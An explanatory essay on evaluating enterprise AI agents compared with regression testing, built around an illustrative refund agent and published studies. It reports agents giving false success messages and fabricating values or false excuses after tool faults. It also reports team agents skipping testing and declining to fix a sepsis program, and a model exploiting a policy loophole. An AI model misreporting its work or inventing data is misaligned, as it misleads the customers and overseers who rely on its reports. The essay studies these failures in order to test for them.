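# How evaluating an enterprise AI agent differs from regression testing conventional software

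## What regression testing checks and what an agent changes

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, look up orders, pay refunds and update records. A team evaluates an agent by giving it test cases and judging what it did with each. Regression testing is the older practice of rerunning a program's tests after a change to show that what worked before still works. The two overlap a good deal, but they differ most where a program's tests rely on an answer written in advance, because nobody has such an answer ready for part of what an agent does.

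### A refund function and its tests

Suppose an online shop has a simple rule. Once customers have proved who they are, the shop refunds up to $100 within 30 days of delivery, and a member of staff looks at everything else. The shop is an invention, and every figure attached to it, here and later, is illustrative. A programmer can write the rule in a few lines:

```python
def decide_refund(identity_verified, amount, days_since_delivery):
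    if identity_verified and amount <= 100 and days_since_delivery <= 30:
        return "refund"
    return "escalate"
```

The tests for this function are a list of fixed inputs, each with the output that the programmer expects.

| Identity verified | Amount | Days since delivery | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | $80 | 10 | refund |
| yes | $100 | 30 | refund |
| yes | $100.01 | 30 | escalate |
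| yes | $80 | 31 | escalate |
| no | $80 | 10 | escalate |

After every change to the code, the programmer reruns the whole list. Suppose a colleague mistypes `<=` as `<` in the limit on the amount while tidying up the function. The program still runs, and four of the five rows still pass. But the second row now returns "escalate", which doesn't match the expected output, so the colleague finds the mistake before any customer does.

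Changes to a program's "operational environment", as well as to its code, are reasons to rerun the list. The definition of *regression testing* in the international testing standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, which the testing company imbus reproduces in its glossary, covers both.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) points out that regression testing assumes the previous version can serve as the standard for the new one. That works when a change only repairs or tidies the code. If the shop adds a feature, the tester adds rows, and if it raises its limit to $150, the tester replaces only the expected outputs where the old and new rules disagree. In each case, somebody can state what the function should return for every row.

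### The refund agent

Now let the shop put an agent in the place of the web form that used to feed this function. The policy stays the same, but it now stands in the agent's instructions as prose:

> Verify the customer's identity. Refund up to $100 within 30 days of delivery. Escalate everything else.

The agent has tools for looking up an order, checking a customer's identity, issuing a refund, sending a message and escalating a case, which means handing it to a person instead of deciding it. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that runs its tool calls and returns the results to it. A run is one attempt by the agent at one test case, and a trace is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results.

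A customer writes that the kettle the shop sent last month leaks, that her husband ordered it, and that she would like the money back on her card. The function received its three inputs ready-made, but the agent has to work out which order she means, when it arrived, who is writing and which card belongs to whom, and it may have to ask her. Much of the decision lies in this step, which the function's tests never covered because a form or a clerk had already done the work.

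The agent can also handle the case in many acceptable ways. It might look up the order before or after asking about the leak, ask one question or four, and word its reply differently each time. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, advises against tests that require a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents "regularly find valid approaches that eval designers didn't anticipate" ("eval" is short for "evaluation").

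An agent can respond differently to the same message, even within the same minute, because the model picks its words partly at random. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in such systems as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that there is a range of acceptable responses where a function had one. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) writes a conventional test as f(x) = y, meaning that input x gives output y, and an agent test as P[f(x) ⊨ φ] ≥ θ, meaning that the result has some required property φ with probability at least θ. For the refund agent, φ might be "no money goes to anyone but the account holder", and θ would have to be very close to 1. A regression is then a fall in the success rate by more than an agreed margin, rather than any difference in output, as it was for the function.

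Two runs with different conversations can leave identical entries in the refund ledger, and a tester can compare those entries exactly. Bhardwaj's claim that equality checks are "meaningless" for agents is therefore too strong.

A supplier can also change the model itself, which the company typically rents. Bhardwaj describes an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the supplier has updated the model without telling anyone. Bhardwaj calls this the daily reality of engineering teams, but names no company and gives no measurements to support the percentages. It is still plausible that an unannounced update could cause such a drop. Under the testing standard, a model update is a change to the operational environment and therefore calls for rerunning the tests, but a team that hasn't heard about the update won't know to rerun them.

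The last change is that the agent's rules are written in sentences, which need interpretation, unlike the function's `amount <= 100`. The harness may enforce some of these rules and leave others to the model. In a well-known benchmark, for example, the booking software returns an error if an airline agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. But the baggage allowance, which depends on membership status and cabin class, appears only in the written policy. The agent itself enters the number of bags to charge for, and the software returns no error if that number is wrong.

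### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an observed result is right. William Howden introduced the term in 1978. The difficulty of finding an oracle is called the test oracle problem. For the refund function, the oracle is the column of expected outputs.

Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function D. It takes a record, a, of the tester's inputs and the system's responses, and returns true or false, though it may give no verdict on some records. They measure D against an ideal oracle G that is always right. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct, D(a) ⇒ G(a), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, G(a) ⇒ D(a), but in general no oracle can be both.

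For the refund agent, a check that rejects only refunds above $100 is complete because it accepts every correct run, but it is not sound because it also accepts a $60 refund to the wrong customer. Accepting only one exact sequence of tool calls and messages that an expert had approved would be sound but incomplete. It would reject most correct runs, since the agent can handle a request correctly in many ways.

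Barr and colleagues sort oracles by their source, and most of these sources are only partly useful for getting a better oracle here.

A formal specification would be the best standard, but the shop has one only for the limits on amount and date, not for the rest of the conversation. The previous version of the agent is a poor standard because its behaviour also varied and some of it may have been wrong.

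Written documentation is the obvious candidate, since the policy is a document. But Barr and colleagues warn that documents written for people are "often partial and ambiguous", and the shop's three sentences are an example. If a customer wants to return one $60 item from a $140 order, it is unclear whether the limit applies to the item or the order. Another customer asks for two $60 refunds in the same week. A third received the parcel from a neighbour four days after the courier left it there, and today is day 32 counting from the courier's delivery. Under the policy, the agent must also verify "the customer", which in the kettle case could mean either of two people. Experienced staff could disagree about any of these cases, and a test of them can't have a right answer until somebody at the shop settles them.

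Some oracles need no knowledge of the business. A crash is nearly always a fault, whatever the program is for, so a tool that watches for crashes works on almost any system. Barr and colleagues call these implicit oracles. Because they are so general, they detect only blatant faults. If the agent sends the payment for the kettle to the wrong account, the payment call still succeeds, and an implicit oracle detects nothing.

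The only remaining option is to have a person judge each case, using informal expectations and knowledge of the trade, but this brings back a cost per case that automation was supposed to remove.

A tester can therefore check some parts of the refund agent's work better than others. In Anthropic's sketch of checks for an almost identical agent, code confirms that the agent called the identity check, that the refund was no more than $100 and that the ticket ended up as resolved. A second language model uses a list of criteria to judge whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Code, a model or a person that scores a run in this way is called a grader. A grader is an oracle in Barr and colleagues' sense, though how far to trust one is a separate question.

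### How τ-bench supplies an oracle

Much of the published evidence on AI agents in customer service comes from one family of benchmarks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built the first, *τ-bench*, at Sierra, a company that develops such agents. They addressed the oracle problem by writing each case so that only one result could be right.

In each τ-bench case, a language model plays a customer, following a hidden instruction that sets out who the customer is, what they want and what they would settle for. The agent gets a written policy and tools that read and change a database. The two converse until the simulated customer ends the exchange. A program then compares the end state, meaning the database's contents after the run, with the end state worked out beforehand for that case. The retail part has 115 cases over a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline part,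 which includes the baggage example above, has 50 cases.

In one retail case, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent may look up any information in any order. It passes if the only change to the database is the return of that bottle to the right card, and if its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The benchmark defines the score as r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1, so an agent that leaves the database correct but omits a figure scores zero.

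Making sure each case had only one correct result took work. If an instruction left out the preferred payment method, the simulated customer might name a different one in each run, which would change the end state. Yao and colleagues ran each case, read the trace and rewrote the instruction, repeating this until they found no ambiguity. They ran each retail case more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never solved.

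Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a good run. The agent might issue the return without first getting the customer's explicit consent, even though the policy requires it, and the database would still be correct. Because agents vary between runs, the researchers also introduced pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same case.

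In τ-bench only the agent can act, but a caller to technical support has to do things too, such as switching off airplane mode. A year later, its successor *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom setting in which the simulated customer also has tools, which operate a mock phone. Its cases combine small building blocks, each with a function that creates a fault, functions that repair it, and a check on the final condition, for example that the phone's service is "connected". A program confirmed that every combined case was solvable and that it stayed unsolved until the last repair. This produced 2,285 cases, of which the benchmark uses 114. In March 2026 Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* added voice calls and a banking setting with 698 internal documents, and corrected older cases. The banking cases still pass or fail on whether the agent made the correct updates to the database,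 however convincing the conversation sounds.

Unlike benchmark designers, who can choose cases with one right result, a company has to handle whatever requests it receives. Even a benchmark's expected result can be open to dispute. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking case in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. Anthropic considers this better than the expected solution, but an airline might well disagree.

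### Correctness and performance

Two words cause confusion when software testers, AI researchers and managers discuss these results, and one is "correctness". The international standard for software quality, ISO/IEC 25010 (2023), defines functional correctness as the capability of a product "to provide accurate results when used by intended users". Under that definition, a refund to the wrong customer is a failure of functional correctness. Designers of agent benchmarks use the term for a correct end state. In WebArena, a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser, the grader checks that an order exists in the shop's records rather than relying on the confirmation page. In business writing, "functionally correct" often means only that the software ran, its calls went through and its output had the right format.

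Conventional testers and AI researchers use "performance" differently. To a conventional tester it means speed and load, and ISO/IEC 25010 defines performance efficiency by time, throughput and use of resources. AI researchers usually mean how often a model is right, and business writing about agents tends to use the word the same way. The companion standard for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059 (2023), calls this "functional correctness" instead, on the grounds that "performance" is too general. It notes that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances", so developers have to measure how often the systems are wrong. The draft second edition, which the European standards body CEN circulated as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* until March 2026, keeps that note.

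A manager who reads that an agent is functionally correct and performs well could therefore conclude that customers get the right refunds, when the team had only established that no call failed and replies came within two seconds. The plainer terms "technical success" and "decision quality" avoid this confusion. Technical success means that the run ended with no exception, failed call or malformed output. Decision quality means whether the agent's actions and statements were right for the case and allowed by policy. It covers not only the end state but also the return that the agent issued without asking and anything untrue it told the customer along the way.

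### How much of the difference is new

Experienced testers may find much of this familiar, with good reason. Ordinary programs also produce wrong results without raising an error. The refund function with `<` in place of `<=` did so, and only the expected output exposed the mistake. Barr and colleagues found 694 publications on test oracles and related subjects from 1978 to 2012, before language-model agents existed, and observed that most testers in industry had no formal specification to work from. They also defined a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as heuristics that sometimes lead testers to the wrong decision.

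Conventional software also produces unstable test results. Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the code. According to research that Bhardwaj cites, flaky tests account for 2–16% of test failures in large software projects. Engineers have usually treated flakiness as a defect and removed it, but some variation will remain with an agent, so the tests have to allow for it.

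The harness is conventional software, so conventional tests suit it. In τ-bench every tool is a deterministic Python function. For the tools in their telecom setting, Barres and colleagues had a language model generate both the code and its unit tests, then corrected the code by hand until all the tests passed. The shop can also unit-test its own tools. If it places `decide_refund` inside the refund tool, the harness will block a payment of $100.01 regardless of the model's output, and the five rows of the table will protect that limit as well as before.

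Writers on agent testing disagree more about how to describe the change than about how to respond to it. Bhardwaj calls for a "fundamental paradigm shift", but the methods in *AgentAssay* (hypothesis tests, confidence intervals, and deliberate faults to check whether a test suite detects them) come from statistics and established software testing. Huo and colleagues also use existing techniques, including metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs for related inputs when the correct outputs are unknown. ISO/IEC 25059 cites an earlier technical report on AI that called for "modified versions" of existing techniques, while warning that conventional testing may not always measure whether an AI system achieves the desired result. Anthropic wants product teams to maintain evaluations as routinely as unit tests, and recommends a regression suite that the agent passes nearly 100% of the time.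 These sources support the view that agent evaluation is an extension of software testing.

On most points, an agent differs from conventional software in degree. Conventional software also has silent errors, unstable results, doubtful oracles and changes made by outside suppliers, but an agent has more of each. The difference in kind, at least from a program like the refund function, is who decides what the rule means, and when. A programmer decided it once for the function, in code that anyone can read. A tester who sees $100 pass and $100.01 go to a person can read the comparison in the code and be confident about every other amount. The agent's model applies the prose rule again in each run, so the tester has no such line to read. If the agent handles the leaking kettle correctly, that is evidence about leaking kettles and spouses' cards, but weaker evidence about the neighbour's parcel.

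The usual measures of test thoroughness are less useful for agents for the same reason. Testers can count how many of a program's statements and branches their tests have run. Huo and colleagues note that such counts miss the agent's choice of tools and its reasoning steps, and that there is no widely accepted substitute. A team could run every line of the refund agent's harness without testing a single request from someone other than the account holder.

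## How an agent can be wrong when nothing has failed

The refund agent can also make a mistake with the leaking-kettle customer that no conventional check reports. In one illustrative run, the agent confirms her identity and then searches for the order under her husband's surname. The search tool takes the name in a field called `surname`, but the agent sends it as `last_name`. The tool ignores the unknown field and returns the latest kettle order from any customer, in this case a stranger's.

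| Step | Result of the call | What conventional checks record | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check identity | "verified" | Call succeeded | The customer is who she says she is |
| Search for the order | One kettle, $60, delivered 12 days ago | Status 200, valid format, normal speed | The order belongs to a stranger |
| Issue the refund | "accepted" | Amount and date within limits, payment succeeded | The money went to the stranger's card |
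| Send a message | "sent" | Message delivered | The customer reads that $60 is on its way to her card, which is false |
| Close the ticket | "resolved" | Ticket closed, no errors in the run | The customer has a leaking kettle and no refund |

Status 200 is a web service's code for success, and the whole run was a technical success. The function `decide_refund`, now inside the refund tool, received a verified identity, $60 and 12 days, and correctly returned "refund". But it treats the identity check as a yes or no, and never compares the verified person with the owner of the order. The run also passes the three code checks in Anthropic's sketch of a similar agent, since the agent called the identity check, refunded less than $100 and left the ticket resolved. The search tool's unit tests pass too, if the programmer wrote them with the right field name.

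Comparing the refund ledger with the correct end state, as τ-bench does, would expose the mistake. But this requires working out the correct end state in advance, which nobody has done for a live request.

### A starting list

Once someone has found this mistake, a programmer can prevent it with a line of code that escalates any refund on an order from another account. Finding it is harder, because a tester needs some idea of what to look for. These seven types of silent wrong decision are a reasonable start.

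| Type | Example from the refund agent | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Misread request | The customer asks whether she could return the kettle, and the agent issues a refund | The customer's messages and the agent's actions |
| Wrong tool or record | The customer has bought two kettles, and the agent refunds the one that works | The record used and the customer's description |
| Plausible but wrong tool data | The search ignores the surname and returns a stranger's order | The tool's result and a second query or another system |
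| Invented data after a tool fault | The delivery date comes back empty, and the agent assumes 20 days | Each value the agent relied on and the tool results |
| False success | The agent says that it has paid the refund, but the ledger has no such entry | The agent's messages and the records |
| Corrupt success | The right refund reaches the right card, but the agent never checked the customer's identity | The steps in the trace and the policy |
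| Error passed between agents | One agent notes "identity verified" without checking, and another pays on the strength of the note | Each handover and the original records |

One run can contain several of these errors. In the kettle run, wrong tool data led the agent to the wrong record and then to a false message.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) checks an agent's actions and statements against the policy, the figures it quotes against the data its tools returned, and its claims about what it did against the calls it made. By these standards, 27–78% of the successes examined on τ-bench were corrupt, depending on the model and setting. An ordinary log lists the tools that an agent called and the parameters it sent, which is too little information for most of these checks.

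Even these comparisons can miss a mistake if the tool data is wrong, because the agent may report that data faithfully. The $60 in the kettle run matches the search result exactly. Cao and colleagues also check whether the accounts an agent refers to match the customer who logged in, which would catch the mistake.

### Plausible but wrong tool data

Real services also ignore fields they don't recognise. Most of an agent's tools call an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial service for finding business contacts. Four calls differed only in how they wrote a job title and a range of company sizes, and all four returned status 200, the code for success.

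| Job title | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

The service's term is `vp`, so an agent that sends `vice_president` gets an empty result and will conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents. The service also ignores a range written with a hyphen and returns the same number as it would with no range. The second mistake is harder to notice, because an empty result at least looks odd.

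Whether a mistake like this causes an error depends largely on where the vendor wrote down the rule. An API's schema is its machine-readable description, which can include a list of allowed values. Li and colleagues sent 219 deliberately altered calls to services from 27 vendors. The altered call produced an error in all 111 cases where the schema contained the rule, but failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where the rule appeared only in a sentence for human readers. Only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters in public API descriptions had a machine-checkable rule.

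Li and colleagues then had twelve models use such services for ordinary tasks. The models detected the silent failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases, they wrongly reported to the user that there was nothing to find. For one set of terms that the vendor had illustrated only with examples, the models used a wrong term in all 88 attempts. After the researchers listed the terms in the schema, the models made no such errors in 89 attempts. All four researchers are affiliated with Monid, whose service carried the calls, but they published a record of every call so that others can check the results.

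*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports similar behaviour in public research APIs, such as gene and literature databases. The researchers sent each of 15 APIs a query without a filter, a query with the documented filter, and two or three with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten APIs answered at least one wrong name with status 200 and the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned 2,921,148 records, 691 times the correct number of 4,225. Some APIs also dropped a filter whose value had a typo, or gave no notice when they returned fewer records per page than requested. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one of these faults.

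Neither study covers a shop's internal order system, which might be better or worse. The shop can find out by sending its tools a few misnamed fields and misspelt values and checking whether they return an error.

### Invented data after a tool fault

A tool may also return only part of the data, or none, and the agent may invent what is missing. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server. They wrote 30 tasks with known answers, each requiring a minimum of between two and seven tool calls. In each faulted run, they made one tool call fail in one of nine ways, such as a timeout, a denied permission or a partial result. Some faults could clear if the agent tried again, while others required it to find the data elsewhere or report that it was unavailable.

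Four agents completed 2,100 of these runs. A language model used as a judge compared each final answer with the known one. It marked the answer as correct, an honest failure or a fabrication, which here means any wrong or unsupported value stated as fact.

| Model | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
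| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Between 6% and 26% of runs ended in a confident fabrication. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so comparing only their success rates would have missed this difference.

The kind of fault mattered more than the model. Fabrication occurred in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned partial data, compared with 15.3% when the operating system refused permission. In 78.1% of the runs where permission was refused, the agent reported honestly that it could not do the task. In one run with partial data, the agent gave total revenue as $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it received only half of the rows and added those up. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, since the agent invented nothing and added correctly. Such a run belongs in the list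 above under plausible but wrong tool data, and checking whether each figure came from a tool would not expose the error.

Kaynar and colleagues call the cause "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts faulty data at first sight and builds on it. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. To test whether the data itself was responsible, the researchers kept the fault the same and changed only what the tool returned. Fabrication occurred in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal.

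Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found a larger difference between open and hidden faults. They asked for values that only one tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made the tool fail in eight ways. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model gave a value the tool's result could not support or declined with a false excuse, such as a nonexistent policy. With a typical business prompt, their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported "ok" but returned "[REDACTED]" instead of the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest. The agents in the study by Kaynar and colleagues sometimes fabricated even after an open refusal, perhaps because they still had a longer task to finish.

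Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do if a tool fails. They then required the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether retrieval was OK or FAILED. Across all eight faults, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. This fix is easy to add, but in these tests the model could detect that the value was missing, damaged or out of date.

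Instructions against fabrication help less when the data looks complete. When Kaynar and colleagues instructed agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but stayed about the same with partial data, at 40% against 38%. An agent won't apply the instruction if it doesn't detect that data is missing.

### Warning the agent or withholding the value

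The obvious next step is to detect the bad data and warn the agent. Dip and colleagues tested this with a check that needs no knowledge of the right answer. Suppose the shop has 40 kettle orders, and the agent asks how many of them arrived last month. The orders that arrived last month and those that did not must add up to 40. If the API ignores the date filter, it returns 40 both times, and 40 + 40 is not 40. In general, where N is the number of records that match:

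N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

The harness sends the extra queries itself. This is a form of metamorphic testing, but the harness does it while the agent is working.

In each of the main experiment's 36 tasks, an agent had to count the records in a 400-record catalogue that met two or three conditions. The researchers built six silent faults into the catalogue's API, such as dropping the last filter or reporting at most five records. Each fault affected every call, and the API still returned status 200, which signals success. Agents on seven open-weight models did each task twice under each fault.

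| What the harness did | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% |
| Warned the agent that the result had failed the check | 70.1% |
| Warned the agent and allowed the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withheld the value | 1.7% |

The 74.0% applies to runs in which the researchers planted a fault, so it is not an estimate of how often agents are wrong in practice.

The warning changed little, even though the agents noticed it. With an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. In 64.4% of the warned runs, the agent still reported the suspect number. Dip and colleagues conclude that agents give a number by default, though the tasks asked for a count, which may have encouraged this. Explicit permission not to answer greatly reduced the average error rate, but the rate ranged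 from 0% to 59% depending on the model. With the same permission but no check, the error rate was 73.3%, because the agents had no evidence that anything was wrong.

Withholding takes the decision away from the model. If a result fails the check, the harness repeats the call once. If the second result also fails, the harness removes the number, gives the agent the reason, and accepts a final count only from a query that has passed. After two rejected answers, the harness returns "cannot be determined". No model gave more than 4% wrong answers under this rule.

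The method prevents wrong answers but finds few right ones. On tasks with a fault, 95.8% of the answers became "cannot be determined", and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. On tasks without a fault, accuracy stayed at 84.9%. This is usually a good trade-off for a refund agent, because it can escalate a case it cannot determine to a member of staff, who can look up the order.

The check also misses any fault that doesn't change the sum. The researchers wrote six more faults after finishing the method and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

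More capable models still need enforcement. Dip and colleagues also tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Without a check, they gave wrong answers in 59.0–89.4% of faulted runs. A warning cut Sol's rate to 11.3%, but Terra and Luna stayed above 50%. When the value was withheld, none of the three exceeded 1.4%.

The kettle run needs only ordinary input validation, which a conventional unit test can confirm is working. In another experiment, the researchers gave agents documentation for nine real APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. Without a guard, the open-weight models gave wrong answers in 89.8% of runs. Rejecting any parameter that the API does not document reduced this to 21.0%, about as much as the full method did. The same check would have made the shop's search tool reject `last_name` and return an error instead of a stranger's order.

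### Responsibility lost between agents

Some companies divide a job among several agents. The shop might have an intake agent that talks to the customer, a search agent that finds the order and a payment agent that issues the refund. If the search agent passes on another customer's order, the payment agent may refund it without checking, since finding the right order was not its task.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied why teams of agents let through problems that a single agent would have dealt with. It compared one agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to make it catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.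 No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and discover that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some said the repair was another agent's job, while others argued that no repair was needed.

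These differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not assign them, so the result does not prove that they caused the gap. In a second task, a news recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Lost responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis result but a weak one for the recommender.

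Neither giving the agents a group chat nor having them review each other's work reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and their teams wrote software and business proposals rather than serving customers. The shop should still test its three agents together on whole requests, because each could pass its own tests while the three of them refund the wrong person.

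### Silent failures in a live system

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the faults or set up the conflict. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures that arose on their own in a live system between April and June 2026. The system is a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, keeps a store of notes and sends messages and digests to its user. It had 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. Wu included only incidents in which the system failed for a time while every automatic indicator showed it was healthy.

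| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating system or other environment | 1 | An invalid character stopped a monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong assumption about data or set-up | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| Error suppressed or stripped of its cause | 5 | An alert reported only "HTTP 502", although the cause was a used-up quota |
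| Error turned into a false report | 4 | A model wrote a news analysis from error messages |
| Skipped step or misleading diagnostic tool | 8 | A finished job never ran, because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Most of these are familiar software faults in the code around the model and could have occurred without any AI, but the false reports are different. In one incident, a nightly job used a model to look for themes in about 290 notes. A malformed character in one text broke a request, and a logging mistake put the resulting error messages where the job expected notes. The model turned them into an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible".

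The incidents went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the shortest, the agent saved a note saying "task complete" in a file that the system reserved for another purpose. From then on, the model answered every message with a code word that the system removed before sending, so the user received nothing. In the longest, a backup failed because the operating system denied it access. The operating system also denied access to the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results that looked normal.

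A person reading the system's output found about 70% of the incidents. Unit tests found almost none, but this is weak evidence about unit tests in general, because the collection would not include a failure that a test caught in time. The details of the incidents are better evidence. For the program that searched for its file in the wrong places, the programmer had laid out the test files according to the same wrong assumption, so the tests passed. In another case, 12 tests passed on a heading format that the live system never produced.

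Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place at the time could have prevented them. The checks could not have fully prevented any, although they might have given partial warning of two. Finding none fully preventable was close to inevitable, since Wu had selected incidents that the checks had missed. It is more informative that 12 of the 15 involved something nobody had thought to check. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would wholly or largely block a recurrence of 13 of the 15.

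Regression tests have the same limit, because a tester can write one only after somebody has recognised or imagined a mistake. The test then protects well against that mistake, but a wrong refund that nobody notices never becomes a test case. If the team takes its expected results from past runs, it may even record the wrong refund as correct.

A new test can also be worthless without anyone noticing. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Wu discovered them after deliberately breaking the system to confirm that a new check would fail, and the check still passed. The shop can try the same thing by deliberately introducing the `last_name` fault into its search tool and seeing whether any test fails.

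Wu's figures come from one personal system, whose owner classified the incidents with the help of an AI model and without independent reviewers. An owner who reads every message closely will find more problems than most users would, so the 70% may not apply to a company. Few people at a shop read the agent's conversations, and a customer who receives an undeserved refund has little reason to report it. Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, and continued to find more problems this way than the automatic checks did.

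## When a silent wrong decision costs more than a crash

If the search tool had crashed on the leaking-kettle request, the case would have gone to a member of staff, who could have found the right order within minutes. Instead, the shop paid a stranger $60, still owes its customer $60 and has told her something false. Dataiku, which sells software for managing agents, argues that such mistakes accumulate across thousands of "successful" transactions until a regulator, an auditor or a customer finds them, but it offers no data to support this. The argument holds only for some businesses, and a team can check whether it holds for theirs by estimating what each kind of failure costs.

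### Fail-stop systems and gray failure

Engineers have long tried to build systems that stop when something goes wrong. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), call a system fail-stop if it fails only by halting, at least to an acceptable extent. A halt is easy to detect, so a spare machine or a person can take over. In a content failure, the system keeps delivering results, but they are wrong. A failure is signaled if the system's own checks detect it and warn the user, and unsignaled if no warning appears. A silent wrong decision is therefore an unsignaled content failure. (Confusingly, Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all, which is nearly the reverse of its meaning in business writing.)

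They define an outage as any period of incorrect service, whether the user gets wrong results or none. By this definition, the refund agent is having an outage for as long as it pays strangers, even if the shop's dashboard shows 100% availability.

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes the same mismatch in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A system suffers gray failure when at least one of its users observes a fault while its own monitor detects none.

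| | Users observe no fault | Users observe a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor reports no fault** | Normal service, or a fault with no effect yet | Gray failure |
| **Monitor reports a fault** | Early warning or false alarm | Crash |

In some incidents, a fault such as a driver bug disconnected a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) from the network. The monitor still showed the machine as healthy because its heartbeats, which are regular signals that a machine is running, took another route through the physical host. No repair began until a customer complained. Huang and colleagues write that, in their experience, gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, though they give no counts.

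Their main remedy is to measure something close to what users experience, as well as whether each component is running. This would help the shop with the kettle customer, who will eventually notice that no money has arrived. But a gray failure is by definition visible to at least one user, and a wrongly approved refund may not be visible to any.

### How delay adds to the cost

A crash usually interrupts the work that caused it, but a silent error can recur with every similar request until somebody notices. In the personal assistant that Wu studied, silent errors went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

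Until someone notices the error, other decisions may rely on it. Huang and colleagues describe a storage server in Azure that was running out of space. A reporting bug hid this from the storage manager, the program that assigns data to servers, so the manager kept sending data until the server crashed. After the server restarted, the same thing happened again. Eventually a failure detector took the server out of service, which put more pressure on the remaining servers until they failed the same way. The automatic responses had turned a small fault into a cascade. At the shop, the ledger now lists the stranger's kettle as refunded, so if the kettle breaks next week, the agent may refuse a valid claim.

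Delay also removes chances to fix the mistake. The shop might still be able to cancel the payment on the day it happens, but two months later the stranger may have spent the money, and the customer may have bought her next kettle somewhere else.

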